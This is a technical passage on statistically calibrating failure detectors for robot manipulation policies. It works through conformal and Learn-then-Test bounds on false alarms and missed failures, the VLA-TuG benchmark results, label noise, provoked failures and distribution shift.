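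A level of 0.0025 is very strict. Even if a threshold produces no false alarms on n successes, certifying a 10% limit requires 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.0025, which means at least 57 successes. A single false alarm raises the minimum to 79. For a 20% limit, 80 successes may contain at most 6 false alarms, an observed rate of 7.5%.

A detector with one threshold doesn't need the 40 starting points. Each error rate can only move in one direction as the threshold rises, so the two-threshold rule from the Neyman–Pearson approach applies. The rule tests each limit at a level of 0.05, and the total risk of a wrong threshold is still at most 10%. A 10% limit on false alarms then requires 29 successes instead of 57. In the example above, the candidate threshold could produce up to 9 false alarms instead of 6 and would need to catch only 44 of the 100 failures instead of 50.

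Learn then Test is more useful when a detector has several settings, because it doesn't require errors to rise or fall steadily with any of them. It could, for instance, choose both thresholds of a detector that raises an alarm only when two scores are high, such as FIPER. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on a similar problem in image classification, where one threshold limited how often the system rejected familiar images and the other limited errors on the images it accepted. They searched over pairs of thresholds with 8,000 calibration images, which is more than the number of labelled rollouts a robot laboratory usually has. With δ set at 10%, the best of their procedures broke a limit in 10% of trials, so it used all of the permitted risk.

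### What VLA-TuG could certify

The calibration experiments used LIBERO-X, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, with GR00T, a VLA by NVIDIA. The policy failed in 1,258 of 2,180 rollouts, or about 58%. The developers trained and calibrated the detector 14 times, holding out different tasks or starting from different random seeds. In each run, they used about 10% of the rollouts on familiar tasks for calibration and another 10% for testing. The calibration sets contained 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. A vision-language model marked the onsets of the failures.

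For each limit on false alarms, the developers searched for the highest early detection target that the procedure could certify in at least half of the 14 runs. The table shows five of the pairs they report, with rates averaged over the certified runs.

| False-alarm limit | Early detection target | Runs certified | False alarms, familiar tasks | Early detection, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Early detection, new tasks |
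|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% | 39.2% | 9.8% | 27.1% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 12.4% | 64.5% | 22.7% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 68.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 84.5% | 59.2% | 77.6% |

The developers list no certified runs at a 10% limit on false alarms. They report only targets certified in at least half of the runs, so a few runs may have passed with a low detection target. But the requirement was strict, because with fewer than 79 successes the threshold had to lie above all their peaks, and with 79 to 90 it could lie below only one.

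On familiar tasks, both limits held in every certified run, usually with a wide margin because the tests are strict. To certify a 20% limit on false alarms with so few successes, the observed rate had to be between about 6% and 8%, so the true rate was probably well below 20%.

The guarantee does not extend to new tasks, where rollouts are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. With limits of 20% on false alarms and 35% on missed failures, the false-alarm limit held on new tasks in 5 of the 7 certified runs and the missed-failure limit in 4. The paper's summary gives a figure of up to 86% for runs in which the bounds stay valid on new tasks, but this is for the false-alarm limit alone, with the limits set at 15% and 30%. No pair of limits held together in more than 75% of certified runs. The developers caution that these percentages indicate only trends, because several runs used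 the same new tasks.

They also compared Learn then Test with two conformal rules calibrated on successes, a constant threshold from peak scores and a time-varying band. On familiar tasks, the constant threshold stayed within its false-alarm limit in only 57% to 71% of runs, and the developers warn that such methods can give a false sense of safety. But a marginal guarantee does not mean that the limit will hold in every run. With 80 calibration successes and a 20% limit, the realised rate is below 20% in only about 55% of calibration sets even when every assumption holds, so the observed result is roughly what the theory predicts.

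The comparison also favours Learn then Test because its results cover only the runs it certified, while those for the conformal rules cover all 14. Learn then Test is more likely to certify a run whose score separates successes from failures well. A fairer test would compare the methods on the same runs and give the conformal rule a high-confidence threshold like that of Tong and colleagues.

On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held much more often with Learn then Test, in 40% to 86% of certified runs. The developers report 0% to 21% for the other two rules, although their detailed results include 29% for the band at a 15% limit. Much of this advantage seems to come from choosing a higher threshold. The constant threshold, set for a 10% limit, produced 15.6% false alarms on new tasks and detected 35.3% of failures early. Learn then Test, with limits of 20% and 35%, produced 15.5% false alarms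 and detected 37.0% of failures early. The two detectors performed almost identically, although the false-alarm limit was 10% for the constant threshold and 20% for Learn then Test.

The number of certified runs is a poor guide to how often another laboratory would succeed, because the developers chose the detection targets after seeing which ones could be certified. Picking the highest target that passes in at least half of the runs tends to give a count close to 7 out of 14. A laboratory has to fix its targets before calibration, because the 10% limit on wrong thresholds applies to one pair of targets chosen in advance. Trying 18 detection targets on the same data, as the developers did for each false-alarm limit, can weaken this 10% limit.

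VLA-TuG's score is more useful than its certificates suggest. The developers measured early detection at every false-alarm rate up to 40%, on a scale where a perfect detector gets 100 and one that raises alarms at random at the first step gets 20. VLA-TuG reached about 67 on familiar LIBERO-X tasks. On tasks that required an entirely new skill, it reached 39, compared with 30 for the best version of SAFE, although the results varied by 7 to 9 points between skills. On other new tasks the two were close. The developers trained VLA-TuG only on the steps before the onset. When they instead labelled every step of a failed rollout as failure, its result on new skills fell from 39 to 22.

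On a real arm with eight tasks, VLA-TuG scored 48 on familiar tasks but only 26 on new ones, not far above the score for random alarms. The developers could not certify useful limits on the arm because each calibration set had only 12 to 14 successes. At a level of 0.0025, even 14 successes without a false alarm cannot certify a false-alarm limit below 35%. The two-threshold rule would lower this to 19%. Moving rollouts from training to calibration would also help, since the developers used only about a tenth of the arm's 145 successful rollouts to set the threshold.

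### How often an alarm is right

With limits on both errors, a laboratory can also bound the probability that an alarm is correct. Let d be the certified early detection rate. The overall detection rate is at least d, since early detections are a subset of all detections. At failure prevalence p, the worst case is a detector that only just meets both limits:

P(failure | alarm) ≥ pd / [pd + (1 − p)α].

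VLA-TuG derives this bound and notes that methods without a guaranteed detection rate cannot provide one. The reported bounds range from 58% to 71% for the paper's certified limits. On familiar tasks, the bound held in every certified run, and the share of correct alarms was much higher, for instance 90% with limits of 20% and 35%.

These figures depend heavily on the 58% failure prevalence in the calibration data. Dividing the probability of failure by the probability of success gives the odds of failure, and in terms of odds the bound becomes

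odds after an alarm ≥ (d/α) × odds before.

If the limits are at most 15% false alarms and at least 15% early detection, d/α is 1, so the lower bound on the probability that an alarm is correct equals the prevalence of failure, 58.1%. A program that raised an alarm at the start of a randomly chosen 15% of all rollouts would meet both limits. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that alarms predict failure better than chance, although the measured rates of 5.3% false alarms and 39.2% early detection suggest that VLA-TuG's do.

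With limits of 20% and 35%, an alarm multiplies the odds by at least 1.75, the highest guaranteed factor among the reported pairs. At a prevalence of 58% this raises the probability of failure to at least 71%. The same limits are worth much less for a better policy:

| Failure prevalence | Minimum probability that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|
| 58.1% | 71% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2% | 3% |

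A policy that fails in 5% of rollouts could therefore trigger about eleven false alarms for every correct one without breaking either limit. The guarantee is just as weak when there is no alarm. If 58% of rollouts fail, a rollout without an alarm may still have a 53% chance of having failed.

To guarantee that at least half of all alarms are correct at a prevalence of 5%, the certified detection rate has to be at least 19 times the false-alarm limit, for example 95% early detection with 5% false alarms. With the two-threshold rule and 90% confidence, this takes at least 59 successes and 59 failures, and some threshold has to separate the two groups perfectly. Collecting 59 failures would take 1,180 rollouts on average.

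## How rollouts are labelled, and what can replace labelled failures

The bounds so far assume that every outcome label is correct. In practice, a person or program labels each rollout by applying a rule, and the guarantee covers success and failure as defined by that rule.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

For the peg task, the rule might count a rollout as a success if the square sits flat on the peg before the time limit. A robot that drops the square, picks it up again and finishes in time still succeeds under this rule. *FailureSpot* labels 500 simulated rollouts from each of three VLAs frame by frame. If a rollout went wrong for a while but ended in success, the labels mark the step at which the robot strayed from the task and the step at which it got back on track. An alarm between those two steps correctly indicates that the robot is off task, but it counts as a false alarm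 because the rollout succeeds. A laboratory that wants such alarms can label recovered rollouts as failures, and its false-alarm bound then covers only rollouts without a serious slip.

Slow or clumsy successes raise the same question. Either label is defensible, as long as the laboratory sets the labelling rule before seeing the scores. If it relabels a jerky success as a failure because its score was high, the remaining successes will have lower scores than future ones, and the threshold will be too low.

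The time limit is also part of the labelling rule. An attempt that would finish at step 420 is a failure under a limit of 400 steps and a success under a limit of 450. Changing the limit moves rollouts from one class to the other, so the laboratory has to recompute its thresholds.

To measure early detection, the labeller also has to mark when each failure began. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, which introduces VLA-TuG, uses the decisive mistake or, if the robot is merely stuck, the moment when a human would take over. If the robot behaves sensibly but too slowly, the onset is the end of the rollout, so an alarm at any time counts as early. These timeouts made up only 0.2% of the failures on LIBERO-X and 1.6% on the real arm. Stuck robots made up 14% and 12%, and their onset depends on how long the labeller thinks a human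 would wait before taking over.

*FailureSpot* puts the onset of failure at the first step where the robot clearly deviates from the task. If the gripper misses the square, grips it on the second attempt and later drops it for good, a literal reading of that definition puts the onset at the missed grip, while VLA-TuG's rule puts it at the drop. An alarm between the two events would count as late under *FailureSpot*'s definition and early under VLA-TuG's, so their early detection rates would not be comparable.

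### Simulators, people and video models

In simulation, a short program can label a rollout by comparing the final position of every object with the goal. This takes almost no effort and gives identical outcomes the same label. Feldman and colleagues point out that the program can use information the robot won't have in operation, because that information is needed only for labelling. But the program checks only what its author thought of. If it tests only whether the square is on the peg, it will label a rollout a success even if the arm also knocks over a lamp. It is also little help in finding when a failure begins, because the goal is unmet at almost every step, even in successful rollouts.

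A person who stops a rollout when it becomes unsafe, as in Feldman and colleagues' method, labels both the outcome and the onset of failure at once, but nobody learns whether the robot would have recovered. Annotating finished videos frame by frame avoids this problem but takes much longer.

*FailureSpot* reduces annotation to the 15% of rollouts about which a preliminary detector was most uncertain. For the VLA π₀, this gave an average per-step AUROC of 0.93, compared with about 0.80 for the same number of rollouts chosen at random. These rollouts can train a score but cannot set the threshold, because they are the hard cases and so are not exchangeable with the next rollout. *FailureSpot* sets its threshold from separate successes.

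Vision-language models can do much of the annotation from video. VLA-TuG's developers used Gemini 3.5 Flash in three passes. In the first, the model watched the whole video of a failed rollout, estimated approximately when the failure began, and assigned one of ten failure types, such as a failed grasp or the wrong object. In the second, it watched a slowed-down clip around that time and narrowed the onset to a single frame. In the third, it described each three-second window in a few words, which the developers used as an additional training signal for the detector.

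Annotating a failed rollout this way costs about one cent. If 2% of rollouts fail, collecting 19 failures takes 32 hours of robot time, and annotating them would cost about 20 cents.

The three passes require rollouts that have already been sorted into successes and failures. *I-FailSense* (2025) presents a vision-language model that classifies a recorded rollout as a success or a failure, given the instruction. The paper trains the model on rollouts in which the robot's behaviour did not match the instruction, and reports that it also recognises control errors. The model needed only a little extra training for real-world recordings. If a laboratory calibrates on labels from such a classifier, the calibration set will include the classifier's mistakes.

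It is hard to say how accurate Gemini's onsets are, because the VLA-TuG paper reports no comparison with human annotations. Instead, it recalculates early detection with every onset moved 1 second later and then 2 seconds later, without retraining anything. On new LIBERO-X tasks, the 2-second shift raised VLA-TuG's result by 2.1 to 2.4 points and the best SAFE version's by 3.5 to 4.0 points, and VLA-TuG kept its rank among the detectors. On the real arm, VLA-TuG's lead was less than a point, and a 1-second shift put SAFE ahead.

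The test shows that the simulated comparison would hold if Gemini had placed every onset a little too early. Onsets placed too late are more worrying for a guarantee, because alarms that come after the real mistake then count as early, and the certified early detection rate is too high. The developers could have checked for this by moving the onsets earlier, or by asking several people to annotate a random sample of the failures, as Huang and colleagues did for their surgical rollouts.

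### How wrong labels change the bounds

Suppose a share ρ of the rollouts labelled as successes are really failures. Calibration limits the alarm rate among all rollouts with that label to α, on average over calibration sets. A share 1 − ρ of them are true successes, so

(1 − ρ) × (false-alarm rate) + ρ × (alarm rate of mislabelled failures) ≤ α.

The second term cannot be negative, and therefore

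false-alarm rate ≤ α/(1 − ρ).

With α = 5%, even 10% of wrong labels raise the bound only to 5.6%. The true rate can exceed α only if the mislabelled failures trigger alarms less often than α, but failures usually have higher scores than successes. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that ordinary conformal prediction still covers the true labels unless the errors follow an adversarial pattern. However, *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that for guarantees about a single class, the kind that failure detectors use, label errors can push coverage up or down, depending on the scores. For robots, the true rate could plausibly exceed α, because the failures that people overlook often look like successes. For example, a square that ends up slightly tilted may well have a low score throughout.

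Wrong labels do more harm to detection. The same inequality limits the alarm rate on mislabelled failures to α/ρ. If 8% of the labelled successes are really failures (ρ = 8%) and α is 5%, the detector catches at most 62.5% of the kind of failures that were mislabelled, however good its score. Their high scores raise the threshold until most of the allowed alarms fall on them. If the labeller overlooked failures at random, the 62.5% limit applies to failures in general.

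This problem mainly affects policies that fail often. If a labeller overlooks 5% of failures, ρ is about 6.5% when 58% of rollouts fail, as in the LIBERO-X experiments, but about 0.1% when 2% fail.

The reverse holds for labelled failures. Let σ be the share of them that are really successes. If at most a fraction ε of the labelled failures pass without an alarm, the true miss rate is at most ε/(1 − σ). Suppose 2% of rollouts fail, and the labeller finds all of them but also marks 1% of the successes as failures. Then 1,000 rollouts contain 20 true failures and about 10 mislabelled successes, so σ is about a third. A 5% bound on misses weakens to 7.5%, which may be tolerable. But the same bound lets at most ε/σ, or about 15%, of the mislabelled successes pass without an alarm. If they are typical successes, the detector raises a false alarm in at least 85% of all successes. Watching the 30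 labelled failures a second time would prevent this and take little effort.

Both derivations assume that the correctly labelled rollouts are representative of their class. If a labeller rejects the clumsiest 4% of successes, the calibration set will lack them, and all of them may trigger alarms in use. This can raise the false-alarm rate by up to 4 percentage points. Similarly, overlooking the least obvious 10% of failures can raise the miss rate by up to 10 percentage points.

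A laboratory that knows ρ is at most 10% can restore a 5% bound on false alarms by calibrating for 4.5%, which takes at least 22 labelled successes instead of 19. If it carefully re-examines 29 randomly chosen labelled successes and finds no failures, ρ is at most 10% with 95% confidence. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a correction for thresholds that change during use. The correction requires label errors to be uniform and occur at a known rate, but errors are not uniform when people overlook inconspicuous failures.

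### Provoked and simulated failures

Careful labelling doesn't help if the policy rarely fails, because there are few failures to label. Successes alone can't bound how often a detector misses failures without further assumptions, so each substitute for labelled failures adds its own assumption.

The most direct substitute is to cause failures on purpose. VLA-TuG did this on the standard LIBERO benchmark, where both VLAs it tested succeeded in most rollouts. Half of each policy's 500 rollouts had objects blocking part of the main camera's view. Even so, one policy failed in only 110 of its 500 rollouts and the other in 169.

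A bound on the miss rate computed from provoked failures holds for natural failures only if the two kinds are similar. If a threshold misses at most a share ε of provoked failures, it misses at most ε plus the total variation distance between provoked and natural failures as a share of natural failures. That distance may be large. The surgical detector of Huang and colleagues missed about 1% of provoked failures but 12% of natural ones.

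Simulated failures can differ from real ones in the same way. Feldman and colleagues recommend starting simulated rollouts from the states expected in use, which removes one source of difference, but the policy may still fail for different reasons in simulation than on a real robot. VLA-TuG recorded how often each type of failure occurred with GR00T.

| Type of failure | Share of failures on LIBERO-X | Share of failures on the real arm |
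|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 37.0% | 1.2% |
| Stuck or no progress | 14.1% | 12.2% |
| Wrong destination | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| Object knocked over, pushed away or dropped | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| Wrong final position | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Failed grasp | 9.0% | 56.7% |

Some of the difference is due to the tasks, since the simulation had 218 of them and the arm only eight. The difference would matter a great deal for a bound carried over from the simulation to the arm. A detector that misses 5% of the simulated failures could be missing 56% of the failed grasps and no other failures. If it missed the same share of failed grasps on the real arm, its overall miss rate there would be at least 31%.

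A laboratory needs some natural failures to check whether provoked ones are good substitutes. If it has only a few, it would do better to train the score on provoked failures and use the natural ones to set the threshold, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the score was trained.

### Unlabelled rollouts and the failure prevalence

A robot in regular use produces many rollouts that nobody labels. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, combine such unlabelled data with labelled examples of the ordinary class, which here means successes. Unlabelled rollouts are a mixture of successes and failures. If a is the alarm rate among all of them and p the failure prevalence, then

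a = (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate) + p × (detection rate).

The laboratory can measure a without any labels, and its labelled successes limit the false-alarm rate to α. Solving for the detection rate gives

detection rate ≥ [a − (1 − p)α]/p = α + (a − α)/p.

If 30% of all rollouts trigger an alarm, at most 5% of successes do, and 30% of rollouts fail, the detector catches at least (0.30 − 0.70 × 0.05)/0.30, or 88%, of the failures. This bound depends strongly on the failure rate p. It falls as p rises, as long as the overall alarm rate a is larger than the limit α on false alarms among successes, so the laboratory needs an upper limit on p.

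| Highest possible failure prevalence | Guaranteed detection rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 88.3% |
| 40% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 30.0% |

The last row does not require knowing the prevalence. If successes trigger alarms at most 5% of the time and rollouts overall trigger them 30% of the time, failures must trigger them at least 30% of the time. Unlabelled rollouts therefore provide information about failures that labelled successes do not.

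They cannot supply the upper limit on p, however. Because the detection rate cannot exceed 100%, at least 26% of rollouts in the example must fail, and the confidence interval that Blanchard and colleagues derive for the prevalence also has only a lower limit. There is no upper limit because policies with different failure rates can produce the same distribution of unlabelled rollouts. For example, suppose one policy fails in 30% of rollouts, and the detector catches 88.3% of its failures. A second policy fails in 40%, but a quarter of its failures produce exactly the same records as successes, and the rest look like the first policy's failures. The two policies' unlabelled rollouts have the same distribution, yet the detector catches only 67.5% of the second policy's failures. To estimate the prevalence itself, Blanchard and colleagues have to add a condition on what failures look like.

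The limit has to come from another source. For example, a warehouse's daily count might show that at most 300 of 1,000 parcels went into the wrong bin, without showing which attempts failed. If the laboratory instead labels a random sample of rollouts to estimate p, it also gets labelled failures that it can use directly.

Sampling error weakens the bound further. With 300 alarms in 1,000 unlabelled rollouts, the true alarm rate could be as low as about 27.6% at 95% confidence. At a prevalence of 30%, the guaranteed detection rate then falls from 88% to about 80%. Any error in the alarm rate a is multiplied by 1/p in the detection bound, where p is the prevalence, so an error of one percentage point changes the bound by about 3 points at a prevalence of 30% and by 50 points at 2%. For a policy that rarely fails, the method therefore needs very many rollouts and a very tight limit on false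 alarms.

The formula also requires the successes among the unlabelled rollouts to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If the lighting has changed since calibration and the false-alarm rate has risen to 20%, the detector may be catching only 53% of failures when 30% of all rollouts trigger an alarm. The formula would still give 88%, because it counts the extra false alarms as detected failures.

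Blanchard and colleagues are mainly interested in using unlabelled data to train a better detector. Write h₀, h₁ and h for the probability densities of successes, failures and unlabelled rollouts. The best test for failures with a given false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the ratio h₁/h₀ is high. Dividing the mixture by h₀ gives

h/h₀ = (1 − p) + p × h₁/h₀,

which rises and falls with h₁/h₀. The rollouts that most resemble failures are therefore also those that are most over-represented in the unlabelled data. A laboratory can train a classifier to distinguish labelled successes from unlabelled rollouts, and with enough data it will approach the best detector of failures, without anyone knowing p. The classifier's shortfall in detection can be up to 1/p times as large as its shortfall in the training problem, so this also works poorly when failures are rare.

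A detector trained on successes alone usually raises an alarm wherever h₀ is low. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule is the best one only if failures are spread evenly over all the records that successes can produce. Failures in which the arm freezes in an ordinary pose are not spread evenly. But if the arm freezes often, such poses are more common among the unlabelled rollouts than among the successes, so the classifier can learn to recognise them.

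### A formal specification of the task

If engineers can define success as a formula, a computer can evaluate past rollouts without a labeller. Signal temporal logic is a language for writing such formulas, which combine conditions on measured quantities with time intervals. For the peg task, a formula might require the contact force to stay below 30 newtons for the first 20 seconds. The formula gives a yes or no and also a margin, which is positive if the robot meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. If the force peaks at 25 newtons during those 20 seconds, the margin is 5 newtons.

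Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use a neural network to predict the rest of the trajectory during a rollout, and conformal prediction to allow for the error. Ten seconds into each of 99 calibration rollouts, the network predicts the remaining ten seconds, and the laboratory subtracts the true margin from the predicted one. For an error probability δ of 5%, it takes the 95th smallest of these 99 differences. If that is 6 newtons, the true margin of a new rollout is at least the predicted margin minus 6 newtons, with probability at least 95%. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the predicted margin is 6 newtons or less.

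The same network can be used for a different formula without retraining, but the laboratory has to recalculate the allowance. Lindemann and colleagues give a second algorithm, which puts a conformal region around each future state and then derives a lower bound on the margin from those regions. They tested both algorithms on simulated flights of an F-16 and on a self-driving car.

The calibration set mixes successes and failures in their natural proportions, so the guarantee covers all rollouts together: at most a share δ of them violate the formula without an alarm. Lindemann and colleagues note that their probabilities are unconditional in this sense. As with any bound on a share of all rollouts, limiting the miss rate to ε requires δ = εp, so the laboratory again needs a limit on the prevalence p, this time a lower one. A 30% miss bound at a prevalence of 3% takes at least 111 calibration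 rollouts. With labelled failures, the same bound needs three failures, which take about 100 rollouts on average to collect, so using the formula saves labelling time but does not reduce the number of rollouts.

Repeating the check during a rollout does not increase the share of missed failures, because a failure is missed only if no check raises an alarm. Repeating it can, however, produce many more false alarms, which δ does not limit.

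The added assumption is that the formula captures success and that the robot can measure the quantities in it. Lindemann and colleagues assume that all states up to the present are known. Contact force is easy to measure, but the tilt of a square is harder to measure through a camera, and few people could write a formula for a well-folded towel. A laboratory could calibrate with true margins from a motion-capture system while the robot predicts them from its cameras, so that the allowance also covers camera errors. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) presents a way to learn formulas from data, but this does not remove the need for labelled failures if learning a formula requires them.

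### Calibration from a predictive model

A detector needs no calibration rollouts if it has a model that predicts what normally happens. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to self-driving cars, which predict how other road users will move and plan accordingly. The detector raises an alarm when the outcome is much worse for the car than the predictions suggested. It ignores harmless errors, such as predicting that a vehicle will go straight when it turns away from the car's lane.

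The model generates many possible futures, and a cost function rates how bad each one is for the car at each later moment. At each of those moments, the detector compares the observed cost with the predicted ones. Farid, Veer and colleagues define an anomaly as an observed cost in the worst part of the predicted distribution, such as the worst 5%. The detector cannot determine exactly where that part begins, because it has only a sample from the distribution.

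With 59 sampled futures, the detector could raise an alarm if the observed cost is at least as high as all 59 predicted costs. The alarm is false if the observed cost lies outside the worst 5%. This can happen only if all 59 samples also fall outside the worst 5%, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The detector can miss an anomaly only if at least one sample falls in the worst 5%, so the probability of a miss is at most 95.2%. The designer can calculate both bounds before the car drives, which is why Farid, Veer and colleagues call the calibration data-free.

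The two bounds always add up to 100%, so only one of them can be useful. Farid, Veer and colleagues attribute this to their analysis, not the detector. The bounds have to hold even for observed costs at the edge of the worst 5%, where the detector can hardly tell an anomaly from a normal case. The same rule does much better for more extreme costs, missing the anomaly about 6% of the time when only one in a thousand predicted futures is as bad as the observed one.

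These percentages describe how well the detector recognises costs that are extreme according to the model. They apply to each comparison at a single moment, and their only randomness comes from the sampled futures. Farid, Veer and colleagues acknowledge that observed costs need not follow the predicted distribution, because they may depend on factors outside the model. If the model underestimates how often drivers cut in, ordinary traffic will trigger alarms. An accurate model can also cause misses, because a bad outcome that it predicted correctly, such as the square falling, is not an anomaly and triggers no alarm.

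Testing the method still required labels. Farid, Veer and colleagues visually inspected plots of 2,568 prediction windows from 260 driving scenes, without using the planning costs, and marked the windows with harmful prediction errors. About 90 windows (3.5%) contained one. Their detector had a higher AUROC on these labels than the four other approaches they tried.

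## How new conditions and interventions break the guarantee

Even with perfect labels, the guarantee can fail when conditions differ from those during calibration. With the threshold at the highest of 19 calibration peaks, a new success has a 1/20 chance of triggering a false alarm, because its peak is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks. If the laboratory then replaces its lamps and the new light raises every rollout's peak score above the old maximum, the false-alarm rate becomes 100%, even if the robot puts the square on the peg as reliably as before. A change that lowers the scores of failures can similarly break the miss bound.

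### What can change

New scenes or tasks usually change the records of both successes and failures, so neither bound carries over. VLA-TuG's limits often failed on new tasks. The score may also stop separating successes from failures. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, which replays 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms, a monitor trained on one task had an AUROC of 0.62 on that task but only 0.54 after a switch to another. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because it does not change the order of the scores.

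Retraining the policy can break both bounds even if the table, the lighting and the task stay the same. Römer and colleagues derive their false-alarm bound for rollouts of the policy that produced the calibration set. A policy retrained to work faster may fail less often but move more abruptly, so its successes may trigger more false alarms. The problem is worse for detectors that read the policy's internal activations, such as SAFE and VLA-TuG, because the same image produces different activations after retraining. In the replayed runs, each task had its own fine-tuned policy, so switching tasks also switched policies, and the drop in AUROC can't be attributed to either change alone.

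A change in the mix of failure types leaves the successes alone, so the false-alarm bound still holds. The miss bound weakens by an amount that depends on how far the mix has moved. Suppose type j made up a share wⱼ of failures during calibration and makes up a share vⱼ now, while each type looks the same as before. If the detector misses a share βⱼ of type j, the new miss rate is

v₁β₁ + v₂β₂ + … ≤ ε × (largest ratio vⱼ/wⱼ).

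If no type of failure makes up more than twice the share of failures that it did during calibration, a 5% bound loosens to at most 10%. For a type that could not occur during calibration, the ratio of its new share to its old one is infinite, so the bound no longer holds.

A change in the failure prevalence alone breaks neither bound. Suppose a gripper motor that stalls at random causes all failures in the peg task. As the motor wears out, it stalls more often, but individual stalls and successes look the same as before. The false-alarm rate is measured only over successes and the miss rate only over failures, so neither changes. But the probability that an alarm is correct does change. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 30% miss rate, it rises from 61% when 10% of rollouts fail to 86% when 30% fail. The share of all rollouts that fail without an alarm also rises, from 3% to 9%, so a guarantee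 on that share, such as the one Lindemann and colleagues obtain from formal specifications, can break while the miss bound holds.

The prevalence of failures seldom changes alone, because whatever makes a task harder also tends to change what successes look like. In Lee and Har's simulations, a VLA completed 95% of a set of long tasks but only 11% when the objects were in new positions, and those few successes may not have looked like the earlier ones.

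### Weighting the calibration rollouts

If the new conditions are a different mixture of familiar ones, the laboratory can give more weight to the calibration rollouts that resemble them. The weights come from the likelihood ratio w(x), which is the frequency of conditions x among successes in use divided by their frequency among successes in calibration. This method assumes that successes under the same conditions have the same distribution of peak scores in use as in calibration.

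Suppose again that someone reveals the n + 1 peaks and conditions but not which rollout is the new one. Under exchangeability, each has probability 1/(n + 1) of being the new one. After the change, rollout i has probability

qᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)].

The threshold is the lowest calibration peak for which the calibration rollouts with peaks at or below it have a total probability of at least 1 − α. If all weights are equal, this is the usual k-th smallest peak. The bound on misses uses failures instead of successes and sums the probabilities from the highest peak down.

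For example, a laboratory has 40 calibration successes, 30 in daylight and 10 under a lamp, but half of the successes in use will be under the lamp. Daylight rollouts have weight 0.50/0.75, or 2/3, and lamp rollouts 0.50/0.25, or 2. When the new rollout is under the lamp, the total weight is 20 + 20 + 2 = 42. The new rollout has probability 2/42, or 4.8%, so a 5% bound requires the highest calibration peak as the threshold. When the new rollout is in daylight, its probability is 1.6%. If the two highest peaks come from daylight rollouts, the threshold can then drop to the third highest.

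If the robot will work only under the lamp, the daylight rollouts get weight 0. The new rollout then counts as one of 11 equally likely candidates, and no finite threshold gives a 5% bound. The laboratory needs 19 successes under the lamp, the same number it would need without any daylight rollouts.

The weights can be estimated without outcome labels from the new conditions if the chance of success under given conditions is unchanged. The ratio for successes then equals the ratio for all rollouts times a constant, which cancels in the formula for qᵢ. The laboratory can therefore count how often each condition occurs among unlabelled rollouts. For camera images, it can train a classifier to distinguish old from new recordings and convert the classifier's odds into weights. Errors in the estimated weights weaken the guarantee, and if old and new images never look alike, the method fails because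 the weights have no upper limit. The method also does not help with a retrained policy, because the policy's scores can change even under identical conditions.

### Leaving a margin for a limited shift

A laboratory that can't describe the new conditions may still be willing to assume a limit on how much they change the scores. If the total variation distance between the old and new peak scores of successes is at most v, no threshold's false-alarm rate can rise by more than v. The laboratory can then calibrate for α − v instead of α. With α = 5% and v = 3%, it calibrates for 2%, which takes at least 49 successes instead of 19. If v is 5% or more, only an infinite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

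Other limits on the change require different margins. If the change makes no set of scores more than Γ times as likely, the laboratory calibrates for α/Γ, which takes 39 successes when Γ = 2. If the change raises each success's peak score by at most c, adding c to the threshold preserves the bound without more data. The same reasoning applies to failures, but with a lower threshold.

These margins need no data from the new conditions, but they reduce detections or cause more false alarms, and the limit is an assumption. To check a limit on the scores of successes, the laboratory would need labelled successes from the new conditions. With 19 of those, it could set a new threshold for a 5% bound and would not need the margin.

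### Updating the threshold from observed errors

The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* adjusts its threshold η after every successful rollout. It applies

η ← η + γ(A − α),

where A is 1 if the rollout triggered an alarm and 0 if not, and γ sets the size of the steps. With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The steps balance when one success in ten triggers an alarm.

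After N successes with F false alarms, the threshold has moved by γ(F − αN) in total. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, a threshold above 1 can only fall and one below 0 can only rise, so the total movement is at most 1 + γ. Dividing by γN gives

|F/N − α| ≤ (1 + γ)/(γN).

For γ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 21/N. After 1,000 successes, the share of them that raised false alarms is within 2.1 percentage points of the target, even if the lighting, the task or the policy has changed. After 100 successes, the margin is 21 points, so the bound still allows a false-alarm rate of 31%.

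This guarantee needs no exchangeability, but it covers only the average over the robot's history. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such methods give up the guarantee for each individual step. A detector can meet a 10% target even if it raises a false alarm in every success on Monday and in none for the rest of the fortnight. The bound also doesn't limit missed failures. To limit them, the laboratory would have to lower the threshold after each missed failure and raise it slightly after each detected one. The margin would then be 21 divided by the number of failures. If 2% of rollouts fail, observing 1,000 failures takes 50,000 rollouts on average.

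The monitor must update only after successes. If it also updated after failures, it would push the alarm rate among all rollouts towards 10%, which would be far too low for a policy that fails 30% of the time. Every rollout must therefore be labelled as a success or a failure. In simulation, false alarms stayed near the 10% target except when the lighting and the objects changed together.

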